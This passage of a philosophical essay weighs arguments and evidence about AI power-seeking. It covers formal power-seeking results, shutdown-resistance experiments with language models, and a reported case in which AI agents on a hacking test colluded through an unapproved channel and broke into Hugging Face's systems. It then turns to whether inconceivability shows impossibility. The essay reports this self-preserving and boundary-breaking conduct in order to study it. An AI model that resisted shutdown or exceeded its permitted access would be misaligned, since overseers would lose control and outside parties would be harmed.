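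Their proof relies on swapping rewards. Suppose the agent values A, B, C and D at 4, 3, 2 and 1, so it goes left. If we swap the values of A and B, it goes right. Every goal that sends the agent left has a partner like this that sends it right, so the goals that send it left can't be in the majority. Of the 24 ways to arrange the four numbers, 6 give A the highest value and 18 give it to B, C or D. The numbers don't matter, as long as they are all different. Turner and colleagues prove that the same holds in larger environments whenever the options on one side contain a copy of the options on the other.

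They define the power of a state as the agent's average ability to achieve its goal from there, over a range of possible goals:

Power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V(s) − R(s)]

R(s) is the reward for being in state s, and V(s) is the most reward the agent can collect from s onwards. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, determines how much later rewards count. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent has no control over the state it is already in, and the fraction at the front puts the result on the scale of a single step's reward.

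Suppose that each outcome's reward is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and that the agent stays with its outcome permanently. If the agent goes left, it gets A's reward, which averages 1/2. If it goes right, it gets the best of three rewards, which averages 3/4. The agent therefore has more power in the state on the right, and going right counts as seeking power.

Turner and colleagues apply this to the video game Pac-Man, in which ghosts chase the player round a maze. They keep the rules of movement but replace the usual score with arbitrary goals. When a ghost catches the player, the game stays in one final state for ever, whereas a living player can reach thousands of others. So for most goals, an agent maximizing its long-run average reward does best to avoid being caught immediately, even though most of these goals have nothing to do with winning at Pac-Man.

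The proof is a good answer to the claim that only a human-like instinct could make a machine resist shutdown, because it doesn't depend on instincts. But it covers only optimal policies in fully observable environments with a finite number of states, and no real system is optimal in an environment as complicated as ours. Turner and Prasad Tadepalli relaxed the optimality condition in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022). They found the same tendency in many less-than-optimal ways of making decisions, provided that changing the goal can redirect the agent's choice from one set of outcomes to another.

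A more basic limit is that the proof counts possible goals without showing which ones a machine will have. In the example, three quarters of the possible goals favour going right, but if the designers reliably produce agents that want A, every agent will go left. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, though they think it may be hard to find one that doesn't reward seeking power in harmful ways.

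### Gallow's objections

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow gives the argument its most favourable assumption about goals and finds that it still proves less than Bostrom wants. Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires are chosen at random from all possible desires. No outcome is more likely than any other to please her, and how much she wants one outcome is independent of how much she wants another.

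Gallow argues that even if having a lot of money would help Sia, it doesn't follow that she will try to get it, and that Bostrom conflates these two claims. Being a billionaire would help Gallow too, but he isn't trying to become one, because of the time it would take and the risk of failure. If Sia's goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, stopping to gather resources would only delay her.

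He then proves that if Sia has to choose once between two acts, she is equally likely to prefer either one. The example of going left or right differs because the agent who goes right gets to choose again. Suppose a lottery picks B, C or D for it instead. If the four outcomes are worth 4, 3, 2 and 1 in some order, the agent compares A with the average of the other three. It goes left if A is worth 4 or 3 and right if A is worth 2 or 1, so it goes each way in 12 of the 24 possible orders. Going right no longer has an advantage, so the advantage came from the agent's control over which outcome it got, not from the number of outcomes.

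Gallow finds three biases that Sia would have even with random desires.

- She is somewhat more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. An act with a certain outcome is more likely to be the very best option, and also the very worst, than an act that averages over many outcomes.
- She is more likely to keep her desires than to change them, at least in many simple cases. If she keeps them, she can pick whichever of two prizes she prefers. If she changes them, her new desires will pick for her, and she may not like the result.
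- She is more likely to choose acts that allow her more choices later, as in the example above.

He doesn't think these biases are much of a threat. Sia's preference for later choices isn't a preference for survival. Suppose she can either take a safe option that ends the game or play a round of Russian roulette and, if she survives, face the same choice again. Playing leads to more choices, so if her desires are random, she is more likely to play. Also, an act can be more likely than another without being likely. People asked to name a number up to a billion choose 500,000,000 more often than 456,034, but hardly anyone chooses either.

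The second bias is the most worrying of the three because LeCun's plan relies on people being able to correct a machine's objective. Gallow accepts that Sia may be reluctant to let people shut her down to change her desires. But philosophers dispute this bias too. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, a 2025 paper whose co-authors include Helena Ward and Jen Semler, argues that an agent can be perfectly rational about means and ends without preserving its goals.

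Gallow concludes that the biases give Bostrom weak support at best, and that the dangers of AI are hard to identify "from the armchair". If so, armchair reasoning can't prove that a superintelligent agent would have no reason to destroy us, any more than it can prove that one probably will.

### Goals that come from training

Gallow sets aside the objection that developers don't choose an AI's goals at random. They train a system on particular tasks, so one would expect its goals to relate to those tasks. The objection seems to help the sceptic, because the three-in-four result assumes that goals are chosen at random.

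Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, reply that training narrows the range of goals a system might have learned but does not determine which one it has learned. Suppose a company trains a warehouse robot to deliver parcels and nobody switches it off during training. The robot's behaviour will fit both the goal of delivering parcels while people approve and the goal of delivering parcels no matter what, because these goals differ only in situations that never came up, such as someone reaching for the switch. Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent learns one of the goals consistent with its training rewards, and they prove that it is then likely to avoid shutdown when it faces that choice in a new situation.

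Their proof uses what they call simplifying assumptions, and the sceptic can question it in two ways. First, developers can include shutdowns in training, as LeCun would expect them to, and this removes some of the freedom that the proof relies on. Second, the proof requires the agent to learn a goal and act on it consistently, which real systems may not do. Turner himself has warned against assuming that a trained system tries to maximise the reward it was trained with. *The Veto Variable* (September 2026), a paper on how AI systems treat human override, cites that warning and concludes that whether the most advanced trained systems represent shutdown as undesirable is still an open empirical question.

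### From avoiding shutdown to takeover

Even if AI systems tend to avoid shutdown, it doesn't follow that they would take control of human affairs. A program that delays a shutdown for ten minutes to finish a report has avoided shutdown without gaining power over anybody. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) points out that Turner and colleagues fill this gap with a conjecture that optimal agents will tend to gather resources at the expense of other agents. They don't argue for it at length. The conjecture would support a fear of takeover if agents came to see disempowering everyone as necessary to prevent a shutdown.

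An agent may have several goals at once. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) notes that staying switched on may serve one goal without serving the agent's goals taken together. For example, a robot that wants to fetch coffee and to do as people ask may have good reason to let them switch it off. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne similarly point out that nearly all nation states seek power but don't usually try to obliterate their rivals, perhaps because they care at least a little about their rivals' people.

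These objections are weakest when an AI could gain the most power, which is also when the stakes are highest. According to *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), power is useful for a wide range of goals, but this often doesn't help us predict what an agent will do, because its options can't be ranked by how much power they give. One option might offer money and another allies, and which is more useful depends on the goal. Absolute or nearly absolute power, though, is useful for almost any goal. The argument from instrumental reasons is therefore most useful for predicting the behavior of systems far more powerful than any that researchers can now test.

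### A shutdown experiment

In 2025, Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, tested whether language models would let people turn them off during a task. Each model worked through simple maths problems on a computer. Partway through, it received a warning that asking for another problem would shut down the computer. The model could interfere with the shutdown and continue working.

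In an early set of runs, OpenAI's o3 interfered with the shutdown 7 times out of 100 despite being told to allow it, and a smaller model, codex-mini, did so 12 times. The full study, *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models*, covered thirteen models and more than 100,000 trials. Many models rarely or never interfered, but in one condition a model did so 97 per cent of the time despite an explicit instruction not to.

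Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind thought the early instructions were ambiguous. The original researchers had told the models to finish the problems and also to allow a shutdown that would stop them from finishing, without saying which was more important. Rajamanoharan and Nanda repeated the experiment but told the models to allow the shutdown even if it left problems unsolved, and the models they tested stopped interfering. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), they concluded that the models had been confused about priorities and weren't trying to preserve themselves.

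This explanation fits the models they tested well, but it fits the 97 per cent less easily, since an instruction not to interfere is fairly clear. The larger study also found that the wording and position of the instruction made a big difference. That would be surprising if the models had a fixed survival instinct, so LeCun is probably right that they don't. But on either reading, the models that interfered seem to have done so to finish a set of maths problems, which is the kind of reason Omohundro had in mind. The ambiguity objection does show that a clear order can outweigh this reason in some models, much as LeCun said a safeguard would.

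Researchers can easily make a model look more determined to survive than it is. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026) examines a test that Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, cited as a sign that AI systems want to survive as we do. The testers had told a chatbot to promote renewable energy at all costs because nothing else mattered. They then let it learn that its company was about to shut it down because of that goal, and gave it a way to prevent the shutdown. A system that takes that opportunity is following its instructions. When Quanta asked Hinton whether the model had a survival instinct, he answered that an intelligent agent can create subgoals. That claim about instrumental reasons is more defensible than the claim that AI systems want to survive as we do, but a test in which a model is ordered to pursue one goal at all costs doesn't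 tell us much about what models do without such orders.

### The Hugging Face incident

In a more serious case outside the laboratory, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, between 11 and 13 July 2026. Nobody had asked them to attack it. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out.

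In August 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published a brief independent investigation of the agents' behaviour and reasoning. OpenAI had meant to keep about 1,200 agents separate, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unapproved channel, and about 700 joined the attack. METR judged that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test scored them, rather than to steal the answers.

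The agents apparently broke into a company's systems because they expected to learn something there that would help with their test, just as the planters cleared the forest because they wanted to plant. Nothing in that finding suggests a drive to dominate. The incident is evidence against the idea that machines will cause this kind of trouble only if someone hardwires the wrong desire into them. It also counts against LeCun's confidence in designers, since OpenAI had intended to keep the agents apart from each other and inside the test, and failed to do either.

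A defender of LeCun can reasonably reply that these agents were taking a hacking test, so OpenAI had told them to break into things, and they kept doing it outside the area where they had permission. Finding out how a test is scored is also very different from gaining control over people. On this reading, the agents had a badly enforced boundary and a habit of hacking, and better engineering would fix both. About 500 of the agents didn't join the attack, which suggests that the reason to join was far from irresistible. METR also had to infer the agents' motives from what they wrote and did, and such records can be misleading.

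### What would separate the two views

Neither case settles whether AI systems will seek control without being trained or told to do anything like it. In the shutdown experiment, the researchers had told the models to finish the problems, and they suspected that earlier training had rewarded models for getting around obstacles. In the Hugging Face incident, the agents' assigned task was to attack computer systems.

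A better test would use an ordinary job, such as reconciling a company's books over several weeks. In one version, the agent could do the whole job with the access it already had. In the other, it would finish sooner if it gave itself authority over its supervisors' user accounts or made itself harder to stop. Both versions would give the same instructions, which would say plainly that people may stop the work at any time, even if it isn't finished.

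If LeCun is right, the agent will leave those controls alone in both versions. If Omohundro is right, it will take control more often in the version where control is useful for the accounts. If it takes control equally often in both, it has probably learned something more like a drive, perhaps by imitating people, and LeCun would be wrong for a reason that neither he nor Omohundro emphasised.

The test would have to cover many jobs and agents, because a single dramatic case could be due to an odd instruction. The experimenters would also need to know what each agent's training had rewarded, and usually only the developers know that for the most capable systems.

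## The reply that these are failures of imagination

Many critics think these sceptics confuse what they can't imagine with what can't happen. This reply is about as old as the computer. Its supporters have backed it with a thought experiment about light, experiments on children, and a list of past experts who were wrong.

### Turing's diagnosis

Dennett points out in *Turing's Brainchild* that Alan Turing was programming computers when hardly anyone else had tried it. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Turing answered objections to the idea of a thinking machine. One family of these took the form "a machine could never do X". The examples of X he collected included being kind, having a sense of humour, falling in love, enjoying strawberries and cream, learning from experience and making mistakes.

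Turing noticed that people usually gave no reason for these claims, and he suspected that they were generalising from the machines they had seen. A man sees thousands of machines in his life. They are ugly, each does one narrow job, and they are useless for any slightly different job, so he concludes that all machines must be like this. Turing thought the sample was misleading because most of those machines could store almost no information, and a computer with a large memory can behave in far more ways. He compared the man to English children who decide that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French.

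This explains how someone could find a thinking machine inconceivable without any insight into what machines can do. It fits Andreessen's remark that AI is no more likely to come alive than a toaster is, and Dreyfus's pessimism about chess, which he based on the weak programs of the early 1960s. It doesn't fit Boden, who knew many programs well, or Searle, whose argument was based on what a program is and applies to a computer of any size.

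Even where the diagnosis fits, the claim may still be true, since people can reason badly and be right. Turing's replies to the individual examples were stronger. He said that people who think machines can't make mistakes have confused two kinds of error. A machine can work exactly as its designers intended and still reach a false conclusion, as language models now do every day. It might, for instance, generalise from too few cases.

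More than thirty years later, Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, wrote in *Why People Think Computers Can't* (1982) that most people still thought computers would never really think, "Not now or ever." The attitude he described was slightly different, because these people agreed that computers did things a person would have to think to do, but called the results superficial imitation. Turing's advice to look at better machines won't persuade someone who holds this view, because they have already decided to call whatever a machine does imitation.

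### The "sense of silliness"

Daniel Dennett made the best-known version of the charge in his 1991 book *Consciousness Explained*, where he accused philosophers of mistaking a failure of imagination for an insight into necessity. His 1988 paper *When Philosophers Encounter Artificial Intelligence* had explained how someone might make this mistake.

Dennett pointed out that an idea can be unthinkable in several ways. It may seem to contradict itself. It may require a concept that nobody has yet, as the idea of a neutrino would have in the seventeenth century. Or it may seem too silly to bother with. Descartes, Hobbes and Leibniz all knew about clockwork, and they could ask whether a thousand gears would be enough to make a machine that answered sensibly. Dennett thought that none of them would have bothered to ask about a million tiny gears spinning millions of times a second, though nothing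 in logic prevented them. He concluded that a "sense of silliness" limits philosophers as much as logic does.

Dennett illustrated this with a 1978 debate at Tufts University, where the linguist Noam Chomsky and the philosopher Jerry Fodor attacked the work of Roger Schank, whose story-reading program Searle later used as his main example. According to Dennett, they first accused Schank of a basic conceptual error, but Chomsky eventually conceded that people might really understand conversation using hundreds or thousands of makeshift gadgets, as Schank thought, and said this would be a shame because psychology would no longer be interesting. Dennett was on Schank's side, so his account may not be neutral. But if Chomsky did say this, he can't have thought the idea was contradictory, because a contradiction can't be true.

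Dennett wrote that philosophers recommend more analysis and argument to tell a real proof of impossibility from a failure of imagination, whereas AI researchers say, "Build it and see." He preferred the researchers' answer, and his essay contains two disputes that researchers have since tested.

In the first dispute, the philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined programming a machine with everything a sensible person knows. He thought the job would take generations and the result would probably be "dreadfully unimaginative". Dennett replied that the Cyc project was already trying something very similar, and that we would see. Cyc never came close to general intelligence, so Putnam's doubts have held up well. In the second, Fodor was sure that neural networks were a dead end, while Dennett had long hoped that something like them would work. Neural networks can now hold conversations, although Fodor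 could have replied that this doesn't make them a good theory of the human mind.

So when the machines were built, the results went against the critics in one case and mostly supported them in the other. Building a machine also settles only what it can do. Searle had said in advance that no behaviour would prove that a computer understood anything, so building one cannot test his claim.

### The luminous room

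Paul and Patricia Churchland replied to Searle in *Could a Machine Think?* (1990), published in the same issue of *Scientific American* as his axioms. They agreed with him that the Chinese room doesn't understand Chinese, but denied that it supports his third axiom, that syntax by itself isn't sufficient for semantics. They constructed a parallel argument to show why.

1. Electricity and magnetism are forces.
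2. The essential property of light is luminance, or brightness.
3. Forces by themselves neither constitute luminance nor are sufficient for it.
4. So electricity and magnetism neither constitute light nor are sufficient for it.

They imagined someone putting this argument to the physicist James Clerk Maxwell, who suggested in 1864 that light consists of electromagnetic waves. To support the third step, Maxwell's opponent describes a man in a dark room who pumps a magnet up and down. If Maxwell is right, the moving magnet gives off electromagnetic waves and should light the room, but the room is pitch-black. The opponent says it is inconceivable that anyone could make real light just by moving forces around.

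The magnet does give off waves of the same kind as light, but visible light oscillates about 10¹⁵ times faster. If the man pumps once a second, each wave is about 300,000 kilometres long, most of the distance to the Moon, while the eye responds only to waves shorter than a thousandth of a millimetre. The waves are also far too weak to see. The Churchlands remarked that Maxwell would have been laughed at if he had insisted in the 1860s that the room was full of light.

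The opponent is right that he can't see any light, but he is wrong to treat this as evidence about what light is. The Churchlands thought Searle made the same mistake when he found no understanding in the room and concluded that handling symbols could never produce any. In their view, his third axiom provides 90 per cent of the support for his conclusion, so he needs a separate reason to believe the axiom, and the fact that the room seems to lack understanding isn't such a reason.

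The luminous room doesn't show that the third axiom is false. Maxwell had good evidence for his theory, because the wave speed his equations predicted matched the measured speed of light. Nobody has a comparable result connecting syntax with meaning, and the Churchlands didn't claim to have one. They expected rule-based programs to fail, because such programs were slow and clumsy at things brains do quickly, and they had more hope for networks modelled on the brain.

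Searle answered that the two cases differ. The explanation of light is entirely causal, but formal symbols have no causal powers except to produce the next step when the program runs. The noughts and ones need no further research, because their relevant properties are already well known. Searle agreed that the analogy would work if the Churchlands said that the hardware might have undiscovered powers. But he said it would then no longer concern strong AI, which holds that the hardware doesn't matter.

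This is a good defence of a claim about programs, but Searle was less convincing when he said there was nothing left to discover. Chess players know all the rules of chess, yet nobody knows whether White can force a win. Someone might know every rule in a program without knowing what the rules amount to together. Searle could reply that solving chess would only tell us more about chess, and that studying symbols would only tell us more about symbols. He may be right, but that reply repeats his third axiom, which the Churchlands had asked for a reason to believe. Anyone worried about takeover is also worried about the physical machines that run programs, and Searle accepted the analogy for those machines.

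The Churchlands made a similar point about Searle's Chinese gym, a neural network simulated by people. No one in the gym understands Chinese, but no neuron in an English speaker's brain understands English either. By the Churchlands' count, a gym that copied a whole brain would need at least 10¹⁴ people, the population of more than 10,000 Earths. They thought it would probably be able to think, and that Searle had confused the limits of his "current imagination" with the limits of reality. Searle conceded that so large a gym might have a mind, but denied that computation would produce it.

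### What children and hurried adults call impossible

Andrew Shtulman and Susan Carey reported the first direct psychological study of this kind of mistake in *Improbable or impossible?* (2007). In their first experiment, they asked 48 children aged four to eight and 16 adults whether various things could happen in real life. Some were impossible, such as walking through a brick wall or eating lightning for dinner. Others were only unusual, such as keeping a lion as a pet or drinking onion juice.

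Children of every age correctly rejected the impossible events. But the four-year-olds rejected the unusual ones nearly as often, according to the summary in *Children's Judgments of Possibility Align With Their Judgments of Actuality* (Pabla, Shtulman and Friedman, 2025). The six-year-olds rejected them about half the time, and even the eight-year-olds accepted them less often than adults did.

To test whether children were taking "could" to mean "should", Pabla and colleagues asked 159 children aged four to seven about twelve events. They asked some whether the events could happen, and others whether they had ever happened. The two groups' answers followed much the same pattern. Many children denied that anyone had ever eaten pickle-flavoured ice cream, and some denied that anyone had ever cheated in a game, though most of them had presumably seen someone cheat.

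Young children notice some difference between the unusual and the impossible. Stahl and Feigenson (2024), in *Young children distinguish the impossible from the merely improbable*, found signs of this in how two- and three-year-olds learned from events they had watched.

The evidence doesn't fit very well with the idea that children reject onion juice because they can't imagine it. *Denying the possible* (Goulding, Shtulman and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which children aged six to eight could often picture unusual events but still said they couldn't happen. In another study, six- and seven-year-olds suggested that someone might get a peacock from a pet shop, then denied that anyone could have a pet peacock.

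Hearing about something similar helped more. Children who heard about a man with a pet elephant were more willing to believe that someone could have a pet zebra. Learning how a juicer makes pickle juice also helped persuade them that someone could drink cauliflower juice, but learning how it makes apple juice didn't.

Adults seem to rely on precedent too. Most people agree that someone could live to 120 but not to 200, though few could give a biological reason. Goulding and colleagues suggest this is because people know of someone who lived a little past 100 and of nobody who came near 200. This is close to Turing's diagnosis. If people judge a machine by its likeness to machines they know, they will tend to call a machine with wants impossible just because they have never met one. The evidence gives less support to the idea that the sceptics need more imagination, since the children could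 imagine the peacock.

Adults make a different mistake when they are hurried. Phillips and Cushman (2017), in *Morality constrains the default representation of what is possible*, found that people who had to answer quickly were more likely to call immoral acts impossible. According to the blog Imperfect Cognitions (2017), they did the same with irrational acts, though less often. Watkins and Brandt (2019), in *The moral landscape of war*, replicated the result for immoral acts. Time pressure doesn't make adults call merely improbable events impossible, however. In a later experiment, adults who had time to think still called immoral acts impossible more than 25 per cent of the time, perhaps because they took "can't" to mean "mustn't".

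These experiments are weak evidence about philosophers who have thought about machines for decades, but they might help explain a first reaction. Someone who hears about AI takeover and immediately thinks "that couldn't happen" may partly mean that it would be terrible if it did. This is only a guess, because the experiments were about things like cheating and onion juice.

### Descartes, Comte and Haldane

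The critics also appeal to history. The Churchlands mention Bishop Berkeley, who found it unintelligible that sound could be waves in the air, and Blake and Goethe, who found it inconceivable that light could be small particles. Three other thinkers left clear predictions and gave their reasons, so we can see where they went wrong.

In 1637 Descartes wrote that a machine might utter words, and even cry out that it was hurt when someone touched it. But he thought no machine could "reply to the sense of whatever was said in its presence", as even the dullest person can. He believed that a machine needed a separate arrangement of parts for each thing it did, and that no machine could have enough of them to cope with every situation. He called this "morally" impossible, meaning impossible for all practical purposes.

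Clockwork automata did need a separate part for each response, but a computer can apply one general procedure to whatever words it receives. Language models now give relevant replies to most of what people say to them. Descartes was proposing a test for telling machines from people by what they do, so a relevant reply has to count even if the model doesn't grasp the sense of the words.

Two centuries later, in 1835, the French philosopher Auguste Comte wrote that we can conceive of determining the stars' shapes, distances, sizes and motions, but that we could never by any means study "their chemical composition or their mineralogical structure". His reason was that we can only look at the stars, and chemists at the time needed a sample to work on. In 1859, Gustav Kirchhoff and Robert Bunsen showed that each element leaves its own pattern of lines in the spectrum of light, and by 1864 William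 Huggins and William Miller had used these patterns to identify elements in bright stars. Astronomers could still only look at the stars, but Comte had wrongly assumed that looking couldn't reveal what they are made of.

In *Mechanism, Life and Personality* (1913), the physiologist John Scott Haldane wrote that the mechanistic theory of heredity is "not merely unproven, it is impossible". The theory required a germ cell to contain an extremely complicated and exact mechanism that could divide again and again without losing its structure. Haldane thought these requirements contradicted each other. In 1953 James Watson and Francis Crick worked out the structure of DNA, which has two matching strands. When the strands separate, the cell can build a new partner for each, so it can copy an exact structure repeatedly with only occasional errors.

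Haldane's mistake is the most relevant to Searle, because Haldane also believed he had found a contradiction, not just something he couldn't imagine. He was an expert on living things, but there was no contradiction. Haldane, Comte and Descartes all did more than fail to imagine something. Each argued from a premise that seemed obvious given the science or technology of the time. To show that Searle has done the same, a critic has to find the false premise in his argument.

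### The failures that are missing from the list

A sceptic can object that critics put Descartes, Comte and Haldane on the list because they were wrong. Someone else could list people who rightly said that a thing couldn't be done. Inventors tried for centuries to build perpetual motion machines, and amateur mathematicians tried to square the circle (construct a square with the same area as a given circle using only a ruler and compasses), but every attempt failed.

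In 1775 the Academy of Sciences in Paris announced that it would no longer examine proposals for perpetual motion machines or for squaring the circle. It had no full proof that either was impossible, but it was right about both. Physicists established the conservation of energy, which rules out perpetual motion, in the 1840s, and Ferdinand von Lindemann proved in 1882 that nobody can square the circle.

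Psychologists acknowledge both kinds of case. Goulding and colleagues mention people who denied that radio signals could cross oceans or that flying machines could leave the ground, but also people who tried to build perpetual motion machines and alchemists who tried to turn lead into gold. The alchemists are hard to classify because physicists did eventually make gold.

The objection is a good one against anyone who concludes from a few famous mistakes that today's sceptics are probably wrong. That conclusion depends on how often confident denials turn out to be true, which nobody has measured, and people tend to remember the denials that later look foolish. But a critic who only wants to refute the entailment thesis needs just one counterexample, so the sample doesn't have to be fair.

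Dennett anticipated the comparison with circle-squarers. He said philosophers look down on AI researchers for attempting what others have proved impossible, but the supposed proofs "are not geometric". They depend on assumptions about what is plausible, like the notorious proofs that bumblebees can't fly. The sceptic can reply that the academicians didn't have a geometric proof either. Whether his position is as strong as theirs depends on when failed attempts count as evidence, and on whether attempts to build thinking machines have failed in the same way.

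Machines are much closer to passing Descartes's test than they were even ten years ago, whereas no perpetual motion machine ever came closer to producing energy from nothing. The comparison is harder to make if the sceptic's claim is about understanding or felt desire, because people disagree about what would count as getting closer.

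## When failure to conceive is evidence of impossibility

The Paris academicians had good grounds for thinking perpetual motion impossible, because capable inventors had failed to achieve it for centuries. An apprentice who gave up after an afternoon would have had far weaker grounds. Failures to conceive of something also vary in how strongly they suggest that it is impossible, depending on who tried and what they were trying to conceive.

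Steffensen examines these differences in *Inconceivability as a Guide to Impossibility*, a paper in his 2015 dissertation. He finds the entailment thesis hard to defend, but thinks philosophers have dismissed the evidence thesis too quickly and describes three ways it might be true.

### Why the entailment thesis fails

The entailment thesis implies that everything possible is conceivable, because it holds that anything inconceivable is impossible. Steffensen cites René van Woudenberg's point that someone may fail to conceive of a thing because she is tired, drugged or momentarily dull. The entailment thesis would then imply that the thing is impossible for as long as she is in that state.

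Steffensen points out that the thesis still fails with a weaker kind of "if" that doesn't allow the step from "if inconceivable, then impossible" to "if possible, then conceivable". The tired thinker is still a counterexample, because she can't conceive of something that is possible.

A better defence takes "inconceivable" to mean inconceivable even to an ideal thinker, who has every relevant concept and unlimited memory, as Cutter (2023) does in *The Inconceivability Argument*. We can know some of what such a thinker couldn't conceive of, such as 0 being equal to 1. But a sceptic who says he can't conceive of a machine with desires hasn't shown that an ideal thinker couldn't. Cutter also restricts the thesis, because he thinks the world might have some fundamental properties that no possible mind could conceive of.

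### Objections to the evidence thesis

The evidence thesis allows exceptions, so the limits of human imagination would refute it only if people failed to conceive of possible things about as often as impossible ones.

Another objection is that one person's failure to conceive of something doesn't show that it is inconceivable. Steffensen replies that conceiving of something isn't good evidence that it is possible either, unless we can still conceive of it given the facts. Before astronomers knew that the morning star and the evening star were the same planet, people could apparently conceive of one existing without the other. Anyone who supposes that they are the same planet can no longer do so. One fact of this kind is enough to show that something is inconceivable in this sense, but to be sure that it is possible, we would have to rule out every fact that might have this effect, including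 facts that nobody has discovered.

This reply is fair, but the sceptic must then name a fact that makes a program with desires inconceivable to anyone who assumes that fact. "It's only a program" is not enough, because many people who know that an AI is only a program can still conceive of its having desires, or think they can.

The last objection starts from Yablo's view that when we conceive of something, it appears to be possible, much as a chair we see appears to be there. When we fail to conceive of something, it seems that nothing appears to us. Steffensen isn't sure this is right. A person who tries to conceive of 1 + 1 being 3 may have a strong sense that it can't be done, which is unlike a football fan's reluctance to think about losing. But his main answer is that evidence of impossibility doesn't have to work like perception.

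### Searching and finding nothing

A detective who wants to know whether a burglar came in through a window examines it carefully and finds no sign of forced entry. She concludes that he came in some other way. Her conclusion is reasonable if a break-in would have left marks and if she would have noticed them. The philosopher Bob Hale used this example, and Steffensen adapts it to conceivability with two conditions:

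- If the thing were possible, it would be conceivable.
- If it were conceivable, this person would have managed to conceive of it.

The condition about conceivability depends on the subject, which may be beyond human minds, so that even a brilliant searcher fails. The condition about the person depends on the searcher, since a poor one can fail even when the subject is easy.

Hale had used the detective to argue in the other direction, that if we search thoroughly for a reason something is impossible and find none, we may conclude it is possible. Schwarz, in *Notes on Asymmetric Modal Epistemology*, doubts that all our knowledge of possibility comes from failed searches of this kind. Steffensen objects that someone who has checked a claim against 110 necessary truths has learned nothing about whether it conflicts with the 111th.

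But Steffensen's own version has a similar weakness. Someone who has tried 110 situations and found none in which a machine wants something might still find one on the 111th try. They can safely conclude that no such situation is possible only if the ones they tried were varied enough that they would probably have found one if it existed. Steffensen also acknowledges that a searcher may end up undecided, as with Goldbach's conjecture.

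### How much a failure is worth

Suppose that Nadia thinks there is a 0.3 probability that some claim is impossible. She then tries to conceive of its being true. If it is impossible, she has a 0.9 chance of failing. (The chance isn't 1, because people sometimes wrongly believe that they have conceived of something.) If it is possible, she still has a 0.6 chance of failing, because the subject is difficult. She tries and fails. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that the claim is impossible is now

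(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.6) = 0.27 / 0.69 ≈ 0.39

Her failure is evidence of impossibility, but the claim is still more likely to be possible than not.

Suppose instead that Nadia is so good at this that she would fail only 0.1 of the time if the claim were possible. The probability is then

0.27 / (0.27 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.27 / 0.34 ≈ 0.79

These figures are invented, but they show why a bare report of failure is such weak evidence. Nadia says "I can't conceive of it" in both cases, and how strongly this supports impossibility depends on how often she would say it even if the thing were possible.

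Steffensen's two conditions determine that number. If the claim is possible, Nadia succeeds only if it is also conceivable and she manages to conceive of it. Suppose that half of the possible claims in this subject are conceivable, and that she manages 80 per cent of those. Her chance of success is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, so her chance of failure is 0.6, as in the first calculation. Even a searcher who could conceive of anything that anyone could would fail on half of the possible claims, so that searcher's failure would raise the probability of impossibility only to about 0.44.

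Several people's failures are stronger evidence than one person's, but only if they would fail for different reasons. If a second person with Nadia's original abilities tries independently and also fails, the probability rises from 0.39 to about 0.49. If he learned about machines from the same textbook and has the same blind spot, his failure may add nothing. Blind spots are also hard to check for. Rescher points out in *Conceivability* that although some things are inconceivable to particular people, none of us can give an example of something inconceivable to ourselves.

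### Finding where the attempt breaks down

A person can sometimes learn more from how an attempt to imagine something fails than from the fact that it failed. Steffensen gives the example of someone trying to imagine a round square. The person can imagine a circle and a square, but when trying to combine them, has to give the circle corners or round off the square. The person knows exactly what goes wrong, and the same thing would go wrong for anyone else who tried.

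One can also start with the whole and try to take it apart. A well-known drawing seems to show a solid fork with three round prongs, but anyone who follows the prongs back to the base finds that the middle one has disappeared. Steffensen notes that a carpenter could probably build something that looked like the drawing from one angle. But a solid object put together the way the drawing suggests can't exist.

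These failures are good evidence for the same reason that contradictions are: other people can look at the place where the attempt broke down.

### Inference to the best explanation

Steffensen's remaining model comes from Gregory's *Imagining Possibilities* (2004). We can apparently imagine a barber who shaves all and only the barbers who don't shave themselves. But since he is a barber too, he would shave himself if and only if he didn't. Once we understand this, we can no longer imagine him, and the best explanation is that there couldn't be such a barber.

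The method can also be applied where there is no logical contradiction. If we suppose, correctly, that Venus and Mars are different planets, we can't imagine Venus being Mars. Gregory thinks the best explanation might be that they are necessarily distinct, since it is hard to make sense of even a cleverer being imagining that they are one planet while supposing that they are two. But we also can't imagine a world with hundreds of dimensions, and he thinks the limits of the human mind are enough to explain that. He therefore considers inferences from unimaginability to impossibility harder to justify than inferences from imaginability to possibility, and he leaves open whether the method works.

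Steffensen is more optimistic, partly because the method allows a kind of experiment. Someone who can imagine a thing under some suppositions but not others has some evidence about which suppositions prevent him from imagining it. For example, a sceptic who can't imagine a computer wanting anything could suppose that it has a body, repairs itself, or remembers the last ten years. If one of these suppositions lets him imagine it, then being a computer wasn't the obstacle.

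### Where imagination can be trusted

Imagination is a good guide to many ordinary things. Williamson's *Philosophical Knowledge and Knowledge of Counterfactuals* treats judging what is possible as a special case of using imagination to work out what would happen if something were the case. Steffensen mentions Williamson's example of a hunter who imagines jumping over a stream to escape a sabre-toothed tiger. The hunter's judgement is probably good because he has jumped over streams before and has sometimes failed to clear them.

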